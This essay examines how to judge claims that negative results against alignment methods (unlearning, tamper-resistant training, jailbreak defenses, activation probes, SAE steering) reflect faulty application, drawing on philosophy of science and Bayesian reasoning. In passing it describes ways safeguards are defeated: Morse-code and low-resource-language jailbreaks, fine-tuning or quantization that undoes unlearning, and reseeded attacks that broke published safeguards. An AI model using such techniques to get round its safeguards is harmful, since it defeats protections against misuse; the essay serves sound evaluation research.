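# Judging the "you applied it wrong" objection to negative results in alignment research

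## What the objection is and which methods it concerns

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering what a language model writes. It found that sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal state into separate concepts, or features, steered less well than much simpler methods. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argued in response that the comparison had partly used the wrong features.

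Exchanges like this one recur in alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. A *negative result* is a finding that a method did not do what people had claimed or hoped, or did no better than a simpler method. An *evaluator* is someone who tests a method and reports the result, and a *proponent* is someone who developed or defends it. *The objection* is the reply that a negative result reflects how the evaluator applied the method rather than the method itself. One person can hold both roles. Wu and colleagues, for example, tested sparse autoencoders and proposed their own steering method in the same paper.

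The methods that draw the objection all work on or around large language models. These models store what they learn in their weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. A model processes text as small pieces called tokens. Each layer in turn computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token, and the last layer predicts the next token. Fine-tuning trains a finished model somewhat further on new data. Unlearning and tamper-resistant training change the weights. Probes take the activations as input without changing them, while steering changes them as the model runs. Jailbreak defenses can do any of these things or operate outside the model.

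### What the methods do

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. A developer might want a model that still explains cell division to a student but does no better than guessing on questions about making a virus deadlier. Retraining from scratch without the unwanted text costs too much to repeat for every request, so the usual methods start from the finished model and two sets of examples, one to forget and one to retain. The basic recipe that Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, describe trains the model to minimize

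$$-L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

where each $L$ is the model's prediction error on one of the sets. The minus sign drives the error on the forget set up, the second term holds the error on everything else down, and $\lambda$ fixes how much the second term counts. For safety, the attraction is precision: the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad survey of AI risks and safeguards, lists unlearning as a targeted way to take harmful capabilities out of a model, and adds that current algorithms can be fragile and can damage other abilities.

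Fragility matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then fine-tune the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. Tamper-resistant training aims to make safeguards survive such fine-tuning. If it works, a model whose developer removed its knowledge of bioweapons will still only guess at questions about them after a stranger downloads it and fine-tunes it on virology papers. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes two such methods. RepNoise pushes the activations that harmful questions produce toward random noise at every layer, so that little remains for an attacker to recover. TAR begins with a similar step, then trains the weights further so that the safeguard survives later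 fine-tuning. Developers who publish weights have few other options, because filters, monitoring and access controls do nothing once the model runs on someone else's computer.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give a harmful answer it should refuse. Writing the request in Morse code has worked, and so has Swahili, a language less common in training data. A jailbreak defense tries to stop this, either by training the model to refuse known jailbreaks or by adding a filter that catches requests like the Morse-code one before they reach the model. Developers hope to let the public use a model that has dangerous knowledge without giving them that knowledge. How well a defense seems to work depends heavily on the attack, so evaluators prefer *adaptive attacks*, which they design with knowledge of the particular defense. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) sets a deliberately low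 standard, sensible safeguards against a fixed list of easily available jailbreaks, and multiple frontier models do not yet meet it.

A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on a model's activations to detect a property, such as whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. The simplest kind multiplies an activation vector $x$ by a learned vector of weights $w$, adds a constant $b$, squashes the sum into a score between 0 and 1, and raises a flag if

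$$\sigma(w \cdot x + b) > \tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$. If a user starts by asking about network scanning and ends by asking for a tool to steal passwords, the score should climb over the course of the request and cross the threshold while there is still time to step in. Probes are cheap because the model has already computed the activations. Having a second language model check every conversation can double the bill, according to Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, whose work at Google DeepMind informed the probes that now watch for misuse of Google's Gemini models. Probes need not be the weaker option, either. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, report a more elaborate probe that caught 93.1% of harmful stretches of conversation, against 72.7% for a language model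 checking the text, with a limit of 5% on flags in harmless validation conversations. Researchers also hope to use probes to catch deception that the model's text does not give away.

Activations are hard to interpret directly because a single number in them can play a part in many concepts. To make them easier to interpret, the first half of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns an activation vector into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and the second half rebuilds the original vector from that list. Each position in the list is a *feature*, which ideally stands for one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. SAEs are appealing largely because nobody has to supply labeled examples of a concept beforehand.

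Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs in order to change its output. With an SAE, the experimenter raises the value of one feature, rebuilds the activations from the altered feature values and lets the model continue. Arad and colleagues give an example with a feature for hair and a text that begins "She saw a". At a low strength, the model continues with a woman in black clothes, as it would without steering. At a well-chosen strength, it writes about a girl whose hair is a mess, and at a high strength it just repeats the word "hair". A simpler method, which doesn't need an SAE, averages the activations over texts that contain the concept, subtracts the average over texts that do not, and adds the difference to the model's activations. Wu and colleagues write that researchers want steering to provide lightweight, interpretable control over a model, whereas prompts are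 vulnerable to jailbreaks and further training can undo fine-tuning.

### Settings, checkpoints, baselines and held-out data

The steering strength in the hair example is a *hyperparameter*, a setting chosen by the experimenter rather than learned in training. So are $\lambda$ in the unlearning recipe and the threshold $\tau$ of the probe. Every method here has several. Building a probe requires choosing the layer, the shape of the classifier, the way of combining scores across tokens, the threshold and even the random seed, since Kramár and colleagues found that probes differing only in their random starting point can vary a good deal in quality. SAE steering requires choosing a feature and a strength, and Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) note in *Look Before You Steer* that the strength needs separate tuning for each feature. Researchers have not settled how to pick the feature either.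 *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the common practice of taking the features with the top statistical scores is not the best one.

The *tuning budget* is the number of settings someone tries, or the computing time they allow, before the final test. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) reports a fairly generous budget. On a model with one billion weights, the experimenters ran 50 trials of each unlearning method, starting from the settings in that method's original paper. They then used the best settings on a model eight times larger and retuned only the learning rate (the size of each training step), because a full search at that scale would have taken too much computing time.

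Copying a proponent's settings assumes that good settings transfer, and often they don't. Yang and colleagues needed up to seven rounds of tuning to find good settings for an unlearning method, and up to six more when they switched to another model or dataset. The training loss kept moving in one direction while the quality of the unlearning first improved and then got worse, so they could judge a setting only by finishing the run and testing the model. An evaluator can therefore copy a proponent's settings exactly, move to a new model, and get a poor result even with no mistakes in the code. Similarly, a proponent's good result may hold only for the model on which they tuned the method.

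A *checkpoint* is a saved set of model weights. A method's developers often release one, which evaluators can test instead of training their own version. Qi and colleagues tested the checkpoints that the developers of RepNoise and TAR had published, so nobody could reply that Qi's team had trained the safeguards badly, though one could still dispute how the team attacked them. Evaluators of commercial systems seldom have such a fixed version to test. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out that companies update many influential models silently, which leaves it unclear which version an evaluator tested.

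A *baseline* is a simpler or standard method used for comparison. For steering, the obvious baseline is to ask for the concept in the prompt. Baselines have settings too, and a carefully tuned method will look good beside a poorly tuned baseline. For this reason, *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) reports searching over settings for most of the older methods it compares. For one of these, RMU, which scrambles the activations that harmful text produces, the search covers seven strengths at each of three layers, or 21 combinations. Proponents and evaluators argue about questions such as whether 21 is enough.

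*Held-out data* are examples used only for the final score, not for training or tuning. Without them, if someone tries 50 settings and reports the best score, that score partly reflects luck. Wu and colleagues split the ten test instructions for each concept in half, chose the steering strength on one half and scored it on the other. Kramár and colleagues used separate prompts for training, choosing thresholds and testing. Rando and colleagues explain that language models make it harder to keep test data held out, because their training text covers so much of the internet that it may already include a test question or something close to it.

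To do all this properly, an evaluator still has to know what the original developers did, and papers leave much of it out. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference, for which experts had listed 8,921 requirements for reproducing the work. The papers fully specified only 45.4% of these requirements, and missing hyperparameters made up 26.2% of the gaps. The sample covers machine learning at large, so the figure for alignment papers could be higher or lower. But wherever a paper leaves out a detail, the evaluator has to guess, and a proponent of the method can later object to that guess.

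### The two errors and what they cost

Anyone judging the objection can make two mistakes. They can accept a negative result that came from poor application, and the field then abandons a useful method. Or they can accept the objection when it is false, and people keep trusting a safeguard that does not work.

Mistakenly rejecting a method could mean losing a useful tool, as research on probes illustrates. Kramár and colleagues found that existing probe designs, after training on short prompts, did badly on long ones. An evaluator who stopped there could have reported in good faith that probes were unfit for a real product. With a different design and more varied training data, the team got probes about as accurate as a full language model acting as the monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. However, none of the team's improvements did much against adaptive attacks, so better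 application did not fix every failure.

Qi and colleagues warn that flawed evaluations can create a "false sense of security" that carries over into policy and decisions about releasing models. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail when someone compresses the model to 4-bit numbers to run it on cheaper hardware, and warns those who rely on unlearning to certify a model as safe. If a certifier accepts a proponent's word that the failure was only due to bad settings, the model could be certified and released with the dangerous knowledge still recoverable.

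Wrongly trusting a method and abandoning it too early are not equally harmful, and which is worse depends on where the method is used. For a safeguard on an open-weight release, false trust is usually worse, because nobody can recall published weights, whereas researchers can return to an abandoned method later. The proponent of such a safeguard should therefore have to provide more evidence before anyone relies on it. When a steering technique exists only in research papers, trusting it wrongly does little harm yet, and abandoning it too early may be worse.

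The objection has to be judged case by case, by finding out whether a better application would have changed the result. With so many settings and so much missing detail, it will sometimes be true, so always dismissing it would mean throwing away good methods. But if it were always accepted, no negative result could count against any method, because there is always another setting that the evaluator did not try.

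## First step: fix the claim and identify the kind of objection

We need to know what the proponents claimed and which part of the evaluator's work they blame before we can tell whether a better application would have changed the result. Suppose a team publishes a probe that "reliably detects" phishing requests, which ask for help with fake messages that trick people out of their passwords. An evaluator trains the probe and finds that it catches 62% of such requests, while a baseline, a small language model that classifies the text of each message, catches 80%. The team replies that the evaluator used the probe badly.

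Nobody can judge that reply against the words "reliably detects". A claim that a test can contradict has four parts, and the team's might look like this:

1. Method and rule for settings: average the activations over all the tokens of a message and train a simple probe on 2,000 labeled messages. Try ten layers with three learning rates each, and keep the combination that does best on separate validation messages.
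2. Models and data: chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and single English messages of up to 500 tokens.
3. Measure and threshold: on held-out messages, the probe catches at least 90% of phishing requests and flags at most 1% of harmless messages.
4. Conditions: users write as they normally would and don't know about the probe.

### What goes into each part

The claim should include the rule for choosing settings because the same algorithm can do well under one rule and worse under another. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* with AdamW, a standard algorithm for adjusting a network's weights during training. They compared searching a narrow range of settings with searching a broad range that contained it. Both ranges had looked reasonable beforehand. The broad range would do at least as well given unlimited tries, but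 with 20 tries the narrow range gave better results on all eight test tasks. On one image task, the error was 22.0% instead of 23.6%. Dahl and colleagues conclude that the tuning rule is part of the algorithm, so one algorithm with two tuning rules counts as two methods.

*AlgoPerf*, the competition that grew out of this work, has such a rule in writing. According to *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), entrants supply their own range of settings, and the organizers draw five from it and count the fastest run that reaches the target. They do this five times and take the median. Because entrants choose the range themselves, those who lose have little basis for complaining about it.

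The claim needs to specify the models and data because good settings often don't transfer. Dahl and colleagues tried 100 settings for each of four training algorithms on their eight tasks. For every algorithm, each of the 100 settings was at least 16.9% worse on some task than the best setting for that task. A claim about "language models" in general therefore covers much more than anyone has tested.

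The measure has to include how many attempts count. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss a study that credited its own jailbreak with an 89% success rate and an older one with 31%. For the new jailbreak, the experimenters generated 392 responses to each harmful request and had a scoring model pick the most promising. For the older one they generated a single response. If one response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is

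$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$$

so the two percentages measure different things, and the gap between them doesn't show which jailbreak is better.

For a defense, the conditions are the *threat model*, which states what an attacker is assumed to be able to do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They warn that without a threat model, either no experiment could contradict the claim or a trivial one could. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds the computing effort an attack takes. For tests with adaptive attacks, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) also recommends specifying the defense's configuration, the model version, the number of queries and what the attacker can observe. Qi and colleagues cite household safe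 ratings as a model of a bounded claim. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, so an expert who gets in after an hour hasn't refuted it.

Few papers supply all four parts. An evaluator who has to fill in a missing part should base it on what the proponents actually did and mark it as a guess.

### What a failed test refutes

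Even with all four parts written down, the evaluator's 62% doesn't by itself refute the team's claim. The prediction of 90% follows from the method only together with auxiliary assumptions, such as that the evaluator's code has no serious bugs, that the labels are right and that the test messages are of the sort the claim covers. Write $M$ for the claim that the method works, $A_1, \dots, A_n$ for the assumptions and $P$ for the predicted result. Then

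$$(M \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n) \Rightarrow P$$

and if $P$ turns out false, all that follows is

$$\neg M \lor \neg A_1 \lor \dots \lor \neg A_n.$$

At least one of these statements is false, and logic doesn't pick out which.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point early in the twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes him as saying that a failed prediction shows there is an error somewhere, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us". One of his examples was Léon Foucault's experiment on whether light travels faster in air or in water. The theory that light consists of particles predicted that it would travel faster in water, but it travelled faster in air. Duhem denied that this refuted the particle theory, because the prediction also relied on assumptions about how air and water act on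 the particles. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument from physics to all knowledge. In his view, a person can always keep a belief by changing enough of their other beliefs.

Proponents can therefore always raise the objection without contradicting themselves. Sometimes they are right and sometimes they are wrong, as two cases from astronomy show. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, calculated where an eighth would have to be, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed another planet, which they called Vulcan. Vulcan doesn't exist, and explaining Mercury's orbit required Einstein's general relativity.

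Both proposals at least told astronomers where to look. Karl Popper made this a requirement in *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959). He lists doubt about the experimenter's reliability among the standard ways of protecting a theory, and proposes rules against abusing them. Under his rules, an added assumption is acceptable only if it makes the theory more testable, and only a counter-experiment can justify rejecting an experiment that others can repeat. "The evaluator chose bad settings" therefore becomes a serious objection only when it comes with a prediction that someone can test and that might fail, such as "with layers 10 to 20 in the search, the probe will catch 90%." Popper also disregards appeals to derivations that someone may discover in the future, and a promise that a later version of the probe will work deserves the same treatment.

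Popper's rules don't end every dispute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes that any assumption researchers bring in and test can also be disputed, and so on without end. Both sides eventually have to accept something, for instance that a program is sound because it has reproduced a known result.

### Three forms of claim

How much a failure counts also depends on the logical form of the claim. Let $S$ be the set of possible settings, $r$ the setting that the published rule picks, $t$ the threshold, and $B$ the set of attacks within the stated limits. Proponents may be claiming any of the following:

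- Some setting works: $\exists s \in S$ such that $\text{score}(s) \ge t$.
- This recipe works: $\text{score}(r) \ge t$.
- No attack within these limits succeeds: $\forall a \in B$, $a$ fails.

One failed setting doesn't refute the claim that "some setting works", and neither do fifty if $S$ is large. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a classic parallel in which failing to see a unicorn in one place doesn't establish that there are none elsewhere. An evaluator can practically never test every setting, so the burden of proof has to lie with the proponents. They need to produce only one setting that works on held-out data, but until they do, the claim gives nobody a reason to use the method.

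The claim "this recipe works" is easier to refute. If the evaluator follows the recipe on the models and data it covers and the score falls short, the claim is false, even if better settings exist elsewhere. Training involves randomness, so a single unlucky run proves little, and the claim should specify something like the median of five runs.

Proponents sometimes publish a recipe and then, when it fails despite being followed faithfully, defend the claim that some setting works. This new claim may well be true and useful, but it needs its own test, and the published recipe has still failed. Popper similarly permits changed definitions but says the modified system needs to be re-examined as if it were new.

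Claims about defenses usually have the form "no attack within these limits succeeds". The phishing team might claim, for instance, that nobody who can try 100 rewordings without seeing the probe's score will get a phishing request past it. One success within those limits refutes the claim, even if the attack was clumsy or the attacker lucky, so "you attacked it wrongly" is not a valid objection. Taking the median across attempts doesn't help either, because a real attacker can try again. Qi and colleagues broke both of the safeguards they tested partly by rerunning the developers' own attacks with different random seeds.

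If the attack did succeed, the proponents can only argue that the evaluator built the defense wrongly or that the attack exceeded the limits. Carlini and colleagues write that if an attack on an image classifier changes the picture in a way the defense never claimed to resist, it is important and useful research, but it isn't a break of the defense.

When attacks fail, the defense's proponents have to be careful. "Some attack works" has the same form as "some setting works", so a few failed attacks don't disprove it. Random testing hardly helps, because a system that fails once in a billion inputs has less than a 0.1% chance of failing during a million random tests. According to *Towards Safe World Models*, a study that runs only one fixed attack on one fixed defense can't support a claim about attackers who know the defense or can keep adjusting.

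### Six kinds of objection

"You applied it wrongly" can refer to at least six different problems, each of which requires different evidence. If an objection combines several, it is best to separate them first.

| Kind | What it asserts | What the proponent must show | Experiment that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty execution | The evaluator departed from the method by mistake | The specific mistake, and why it would lower the score | Correct that mistake alone and rerun |
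| Poor settings | The evaluator ran the right method with unsuitable settings | Better settings, or a rule that finds them without the test data | Apply the rule within a fixed tuning budget, then score once on held-out data |
| Wrong version or missing ingredient | The evaluator tested an outdated or incomplete form of the method | That the part belongs to the method as published | Run the method with and without the part, keeping everything else equal |
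| Use outside the stated scope | The evaluator used models, data or conditions that the claim does not cover | Where the limit appeared before the result did | Run the same test inside and outside the limit |
| Wrong measure or task | The score does not reflect what the proponents claimed | What the claim counts as success, and how the evaluator's score differs | Rescore the stored outputs by the claimed measure, or run the claimed task |
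| Baseline given more effort | The comparison favored the simpler method | How much tuning, data and computing time each method received | Tune both within equal budgets and compare again |

All six could be raised about the phishing probe. Suppose the evaluator's program adds filler tokens to make all messages equally long and includes those tokens when it averages the activations. That is faulty execution, and the team only needs to point to the line of code. If nobody can find a mistake but the team still suspects one, the evaluator can run a *positive control*, a case where the right procedure must succeed. Here, that is the team's own model and messages. If the evaluator's program reaches 90% on them, a serious bug is unlikely. If it doesn't, the team should run its own program on the same files, because the original 90% may have been wrong.

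If the evaluator had skipped the search to save time and used layer 20 because it was best for the team's model, the team could object that the settings were poor. The evaluator would have departed from the recipe, and the remedy would be to run all 30 combinations. If the evaluator did run all 30, the team would in effect be admitting that the recipe fails on this model by objecting to the settings. The team can propose a better rule for choosing settings, but the rule must not use the test messages. In the steering dispute, Arad and colleagues proposed a rule for selecting features, which *From Input to Output* (2026) has since improved on.

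Suppose the team's 2,000 training messages included near misses, such as questions about how to recognize a phishing email, and the evaluator's did not. Whether this counts as a missing ingredient depends on what the team published. If the paper described the near misses, the evaluator left out part of the method. If the team mentions them only now, the evaluator tested the published method correctly, and the version with near misses is a new one. Either way, training the probe with and without them shows how much they matter. Version disputes can also arise because the method has changed, as when TAR's developers corrected its training data and released a second checkpoint.

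An objection about scope is valid only if the team stated the limit in advance. Suppose the evaluator used conversations of 5,000 tokens, with the request spread over many turns. The four-part claim above excludes such conversations, so a test on short messages might still support it. If it did, both findings would be correct, because the probe would work on short messages and fail on long conversations. But if the team claimed only that the probe detects phishing requests "reliably", the claim covered long conversations too. The team can narrow its claim afterwards, but the original claim has failed.

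The measure would be at fault if the evaluator's labels counted every message that mentions phishing as a phishing request. The probe would then lose a point for correctly letting through "Is this email from my bank genuine?" Relabeling the messages and rescoring the stored outputs takes a few hours and no new training. Objections to the task go further, because they concern what the method is for. *Position* (2025) defends SAEs by arguing that the negative results concern acting on known concepts, whereas SAEs are good at discovering unknown ones. Rescoring can't settle that argument, which needs an experiment on discovery with a baseline that also looks for unknown concepts.

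Finally, the team might object that the evaluator tried 200 settings for the text classifier and only 30 for the probe. This objection affects only the comparison with the classifier's 80%. Extra tuning of the classifier doesn't lower the probe's own score of 62%, which is still below 90%.

The complaint does have substance when the claim is that one method beats another. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, repeated a well-known comparison of two training algorithms, SGD and Adam, on an image classifier. When they searched over learning rates and left Adam's other settings at their defaults, SGD performed better. When they also tuned one more of Adam's settings, the two were essentially equal. They stress that significance tests don't protect against this problem, because the tests don't account for the choice of which settings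 to search.

Neglected baselines can just as easily make a new method look better than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at a study that gave each of 17 jailbreaks about 50 attempts but gave plain harmful requests only one. On one model, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time. With 50 attempts and more varied responses, the researchers got 83%, close to the 88% that the study had reported for its best jailbreak, though the two figures come from different scoring systems.

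"Equal effort" needs a unit, such as the number of settings tried or the time spent. Training a simple probe may take seconds and fine-tuning a language model an hour, so trying 30 settings of each is very different from spending an hour on each. Reporting results for several budgets, in both units, leaves less to argue about.

When an attack has broken a defense, only some of the six kinds of objection can still be raised. The defense may have been built wrongly, through faulty execution, poor settings or a missing ingredient, or the attack may have fallen outside the defense's stated scope. An objection to the measure is relevant only if there is doubt about whether the attack succeeded.

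### When success is vague

It is often unclear whether an attack on a language model succeeded. Rando and colleagues contrast language models with image classifiers, where an attack succeeds if the classifier mislabels a slightly altered picture. For a jailbreak, someone has to decide whether a page of free text is harmful, and evaluators usually leave this to a second language model, called a *judge*. Many judges count any response that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it contains nothing dangerous. Some attacks that fool the defended model also fool the judge. A defense that filters outputs with a model much like the judge can score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful outputs the judge misses.

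Judges can distort a comparison even when they are equally accurate on both systems. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of attacks truly succeed, and the judge recognizes a fraction $p$ of the real successes and wrongly counts a fraction $q$ of the failures. The success rate it reports will be, on average,

$$p\,\alpha + q\,(1 - \alpha).$$

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each. For the first system, the judge counts 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones as successes ($p = 0.9$, $q = 0.3$), which gives a reported rate of 60%. For the second, $p = 0.76$ and $q = 0.16$, which gives 46%. Defenders of the first system might blame poor settings and spend weeks on tuning, even though the difference comes from the judge's errors.

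The test items can be as doubtful as the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts about political activities that the study of 17 jailbreaks had treated as violations of OpenAI's usage policy. They found that answering one of the prompts would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

When nobody has defined success, a single failure can fit several kinds of objection. Imagine a user asks for a convincing fake bank email to use in staff security training. The evaluator labels this a phishing request, and the probe lets it through. The team could call the label wrong (measure), point out that the probe was never meant to cover training exercises (scope), suggest a lower threshold (settings), or add such messages to the training data (missing ingredient). Each response is plausible and leads to a different experiment. At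 least two of them would have been ruled out if the original claim had included a sentence on whether requests with a legitimate stated purpose count.

Unlearning has the same problem on a larger scale. According to Rando and colleagues, the term originally meant removing the influence of particular training examples, so that the model became indistinguishable from one that had never seen them. That standard doesn't carry over to a whole topic such as bioweapons. If a model still explains how a virus enters a cell, readers will disagree about whether the method failed or worked as intended.

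Evaluators can keep every raw output so that anyone can score the same run by both the evaluator's definition of success and the proponents'. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their released code. They had to run new experiments for their own case study because the existing logs weren't detailed enough. If the phishing probe falls short of 90% under both definitions, the team can no longer blame the evaluator's definition.

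## Second step: weigh the objection before running anything new

The phishing team claimed that its probe catches 90% of phishing requests, but an evaluator got 62%. Once the team has said what it thinks the evaluator did wrong, it helps to work out how much the existing result counts against the claim before rerunning the test. Reruns take time and money, and someone may have to decide today whether to rely on the probe.

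### How far a failure should lower belief

Let $W$ mean that the method works as claimed and $F$ that a test of it failed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

$$P(W\mid F)=\frac{P(F\mid W)\,P(W)}{P(F\mid W)\,P(W)+P(F\mid \neg W)\,P(\neg W)}.$$

Take these inputs, which are only illustrative:

- Before the test, a reader thinks the method works with probability 0.5.
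- The evaluator applies the method faultily with probability 0.4, and a faulty application always fails.
- A correct application of a working method succeeds with probability 0.9.
- A useless method appears to succeed with probability 0.05.

A working method can fail because of a fault, or because of bad luck in a correct application:

$$P(F\mid W)=0.4+0.6\times 0.1=0.46$$

A useless method fails with probability 0.95, so

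$$P(W\mid F)=\frac{0.5\times 0.46}{0.5\times 0.46+0.5\times 0.95}=\frac{0.230}{0.705}\approx 0.33.$$

The reader's belief drops from 0.5 to about 0.33. The drop is modest because a useless method is only about twice as likely to fail this test as a working one.

Suppose the evaluator had first run the positive control on the team's own model and messages and got the expected 90%. If that cuts the chance of a fault to 0.05, then $P(F\mid W)=0.05+0.95\times 0.1=0.145$, and one failure leaves

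$$\frac{0.5\times 0.145}{0.5\times 0.145+0.5\times 0.95}\approx 0.13.$$

Without a control, even two failures by separate evaluators would leave 0.19. Three would leave about 0.10, provided that a fault in one test makes a fault in the others no more likely (the equal priors cancel):

$$\frac{0.46^3}{0.46^3+0.95^3}=\frac{0.097}{0.097+0.857}\approx 0.10$$

Often the faults aren't independent. Three evaluators may use the same buggy code library, or misread the same sentence in the paper. If all three tests share one possible fault, a working method fails all of them with probability $0.4+0.6\times 0.1^3\approx 0.401$, and

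$$\frac{0.401}{0.401+0.857}\approx 0.32.$$

So the second and third failures add almost no evidence. Before counting negative results, it is worth checking whether the evaluators shared code, data or settings.

The answer also moves with the other inputs:

| Change to the inputs | Belief after one failure, fault probability 0.4 | Belief after one failure, fault probability 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.13 |
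| Reader starts at 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Reader starts at 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Working method succeeds only half the time | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Useless method appears to succeed 30% of the time | 0.40 | 0.17 |

A proponent who started at 0.9 can reasonably still be at 0.81 after a failure that leaves a skeptic at 0.11. The positive control helps least when the method gives erratic results even when applied well. In that case the evaluator should repeat the run. After a control, five failures in a row would lower 0.5 to about 0.09, even if any remaining fault would affect all five runs.

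The objection affects the calculation through the probability of a fault. That probability is set at 0.4 to allow for the general possibility that something went wrong, so a proponent who only says "you may have applied it badly" gives the reader no reason to change it. If the proponent identifies a fault that would make any method fail, the probability rises to 1 and belief returns to 0.51, roughly where it began, because the failure is no longer evidence about the method. Many faults only reduce a working method's chance of success. If the evaluator's mistake lowered that chance from 0.9 to 0.6, the failure still brings belief down to about 0.30.

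### Four tests of an objection

Nobody can look up the true probability of a fault, so a reader has to estimate it from what the proponents say. An objection deserves more weight if:

1. it names a specific departure from the method;
2. the proponents stated the requirement before the failure;
3. it predicts a result that someone can check;
4. the proponents would apply it equally to successes.

All four have counterexamples, so none of them can decide a case alone.

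Anyone with the code can confirm a specific departure from the method, such as "the evaluator included filler tokens in the average". A vague objection, such as "the evaluator lacks experience with probes", is harder to check but can still be true. The sociologist Harry Collins studied physicists who tried to copy a type of laser, and concluded that experimental skill is best, or only, passed on by people who already have it. Feiten, in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, quotes his view that such ability "cannot be fully explicated". If so, a competent outsider could follow every written instruction and still fail, and nobody could say why. The method's proponents couldn't name the departure in that case, but they could demonstrate the method themselves. A specific departure can also be harmless, such as using a different brand of processor.

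Stating requirements in advance matters because any two experiments differ in hundreds of ways, and it is easy to call one of those differences essential after a failure. But sometimes nobody knows of a requirement until a failure reveals it. Before researchers such as Kramár and colleagues tried probes on long prompts, for instance, developers could hardly have warned that training on short ones wasn't enough. An objection based on such a requirement can be correct and still fail to defend the published claim, because a user who followed the publication would have had the same failure.

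A checkable prediction can also be too weak to defend the original claim. Suppose the phishing team predicts that removing the filler tokens will raise the score, the evaluator removes them, and the score goes from 62% to 64%. The prediction came true, but the score is still far below the claimed 90%. The team should predict an improvement large enough to change the conclusion. Outsiders can't check some correct objections, for instance because the necessary training data are secret. Readers then have little basis for believing them.

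Suppose a second evaluator had used the same program, filler tokens included, and reported 91%. If the team advertises that result, it can't dismiss the 62% because of the filler tokens. However, some faults bias results in only one direction. Training too briefly can make a good method look bad but will rarely make a bad one look good, so a success after short training can count in full while a failure doesn't. The illustrative numbers assume faults of this kind, and a single success would raise belief from 0.5 to 0.92. If faulty tests instead succeeded half the time whether or not the method works, a success would raise it only to 0.76. Proponents who want to treat successes and failures differently should explain why the fault can't produce a false success.

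### One rescue after another

When a rerun answers one objection, proponents often raise another. In 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging such a series as a whole. He argued that scientists protect the core of a research program by adjusting the assumptions around it. He called a program *progressive* if the adjustments predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and *degenerating* if they only account for known failures.

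Lakatos made up a story about an astronomer who sees a planet stray from its predicted path. The astronomer proposes that an unseen planet is pulling it. When a larger telescope finds nothing, he proposes that a cloud of dust is hiding the unseen planet. When a satellite finds no dust, he proposes that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. Each proposal is specific and testable, so each would pass Popper's rule about added assumptions. The problem is visible only when looking at the whole series, in which no prediction comes true.

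The filler-token objection could be a progressive rescue. Short messages need the most filler, so if filler caused the failure, the probe should have missed far more short phishing requests than long ones. The evaluator can check this in a few minutes using the stored outputs. If the pattern is absent and the team then blames the random seed, then the labels, then the layer, each new objection deserves less weight than the one before.

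Lakatos set no deadline for giving up on a research program, and one that has done badly for years can recover. That is tolerable when researchers are deciding whether to keep working on a method. But someone deciding whether to release a model's weights next month has to rely on the predictions that have already come true.

### Can anyone tell a bad test from a bad method?

So far we have assumed that the quality of a test can be judged separately from its result. Collins denied this for cases where scientists are still arguing about whether a phenomenon exists. He called the problem the *experimenter's regress*. It runs roughly as follows:

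1. A result counts for or against a phenomenon only if the experimenter did the experiment competently.
2. Experimental work takes skill that nobody can fully write down, so following instructions doesn't guarantee competence.
3. The only real sign of competence is getting the correct outcome.
4. While the phenomenon is in dispute, people disagree about what the correct outcome is.
5. Therefore they can't settle who was competent without first settling the dispute, and experiments alone can't settle it.

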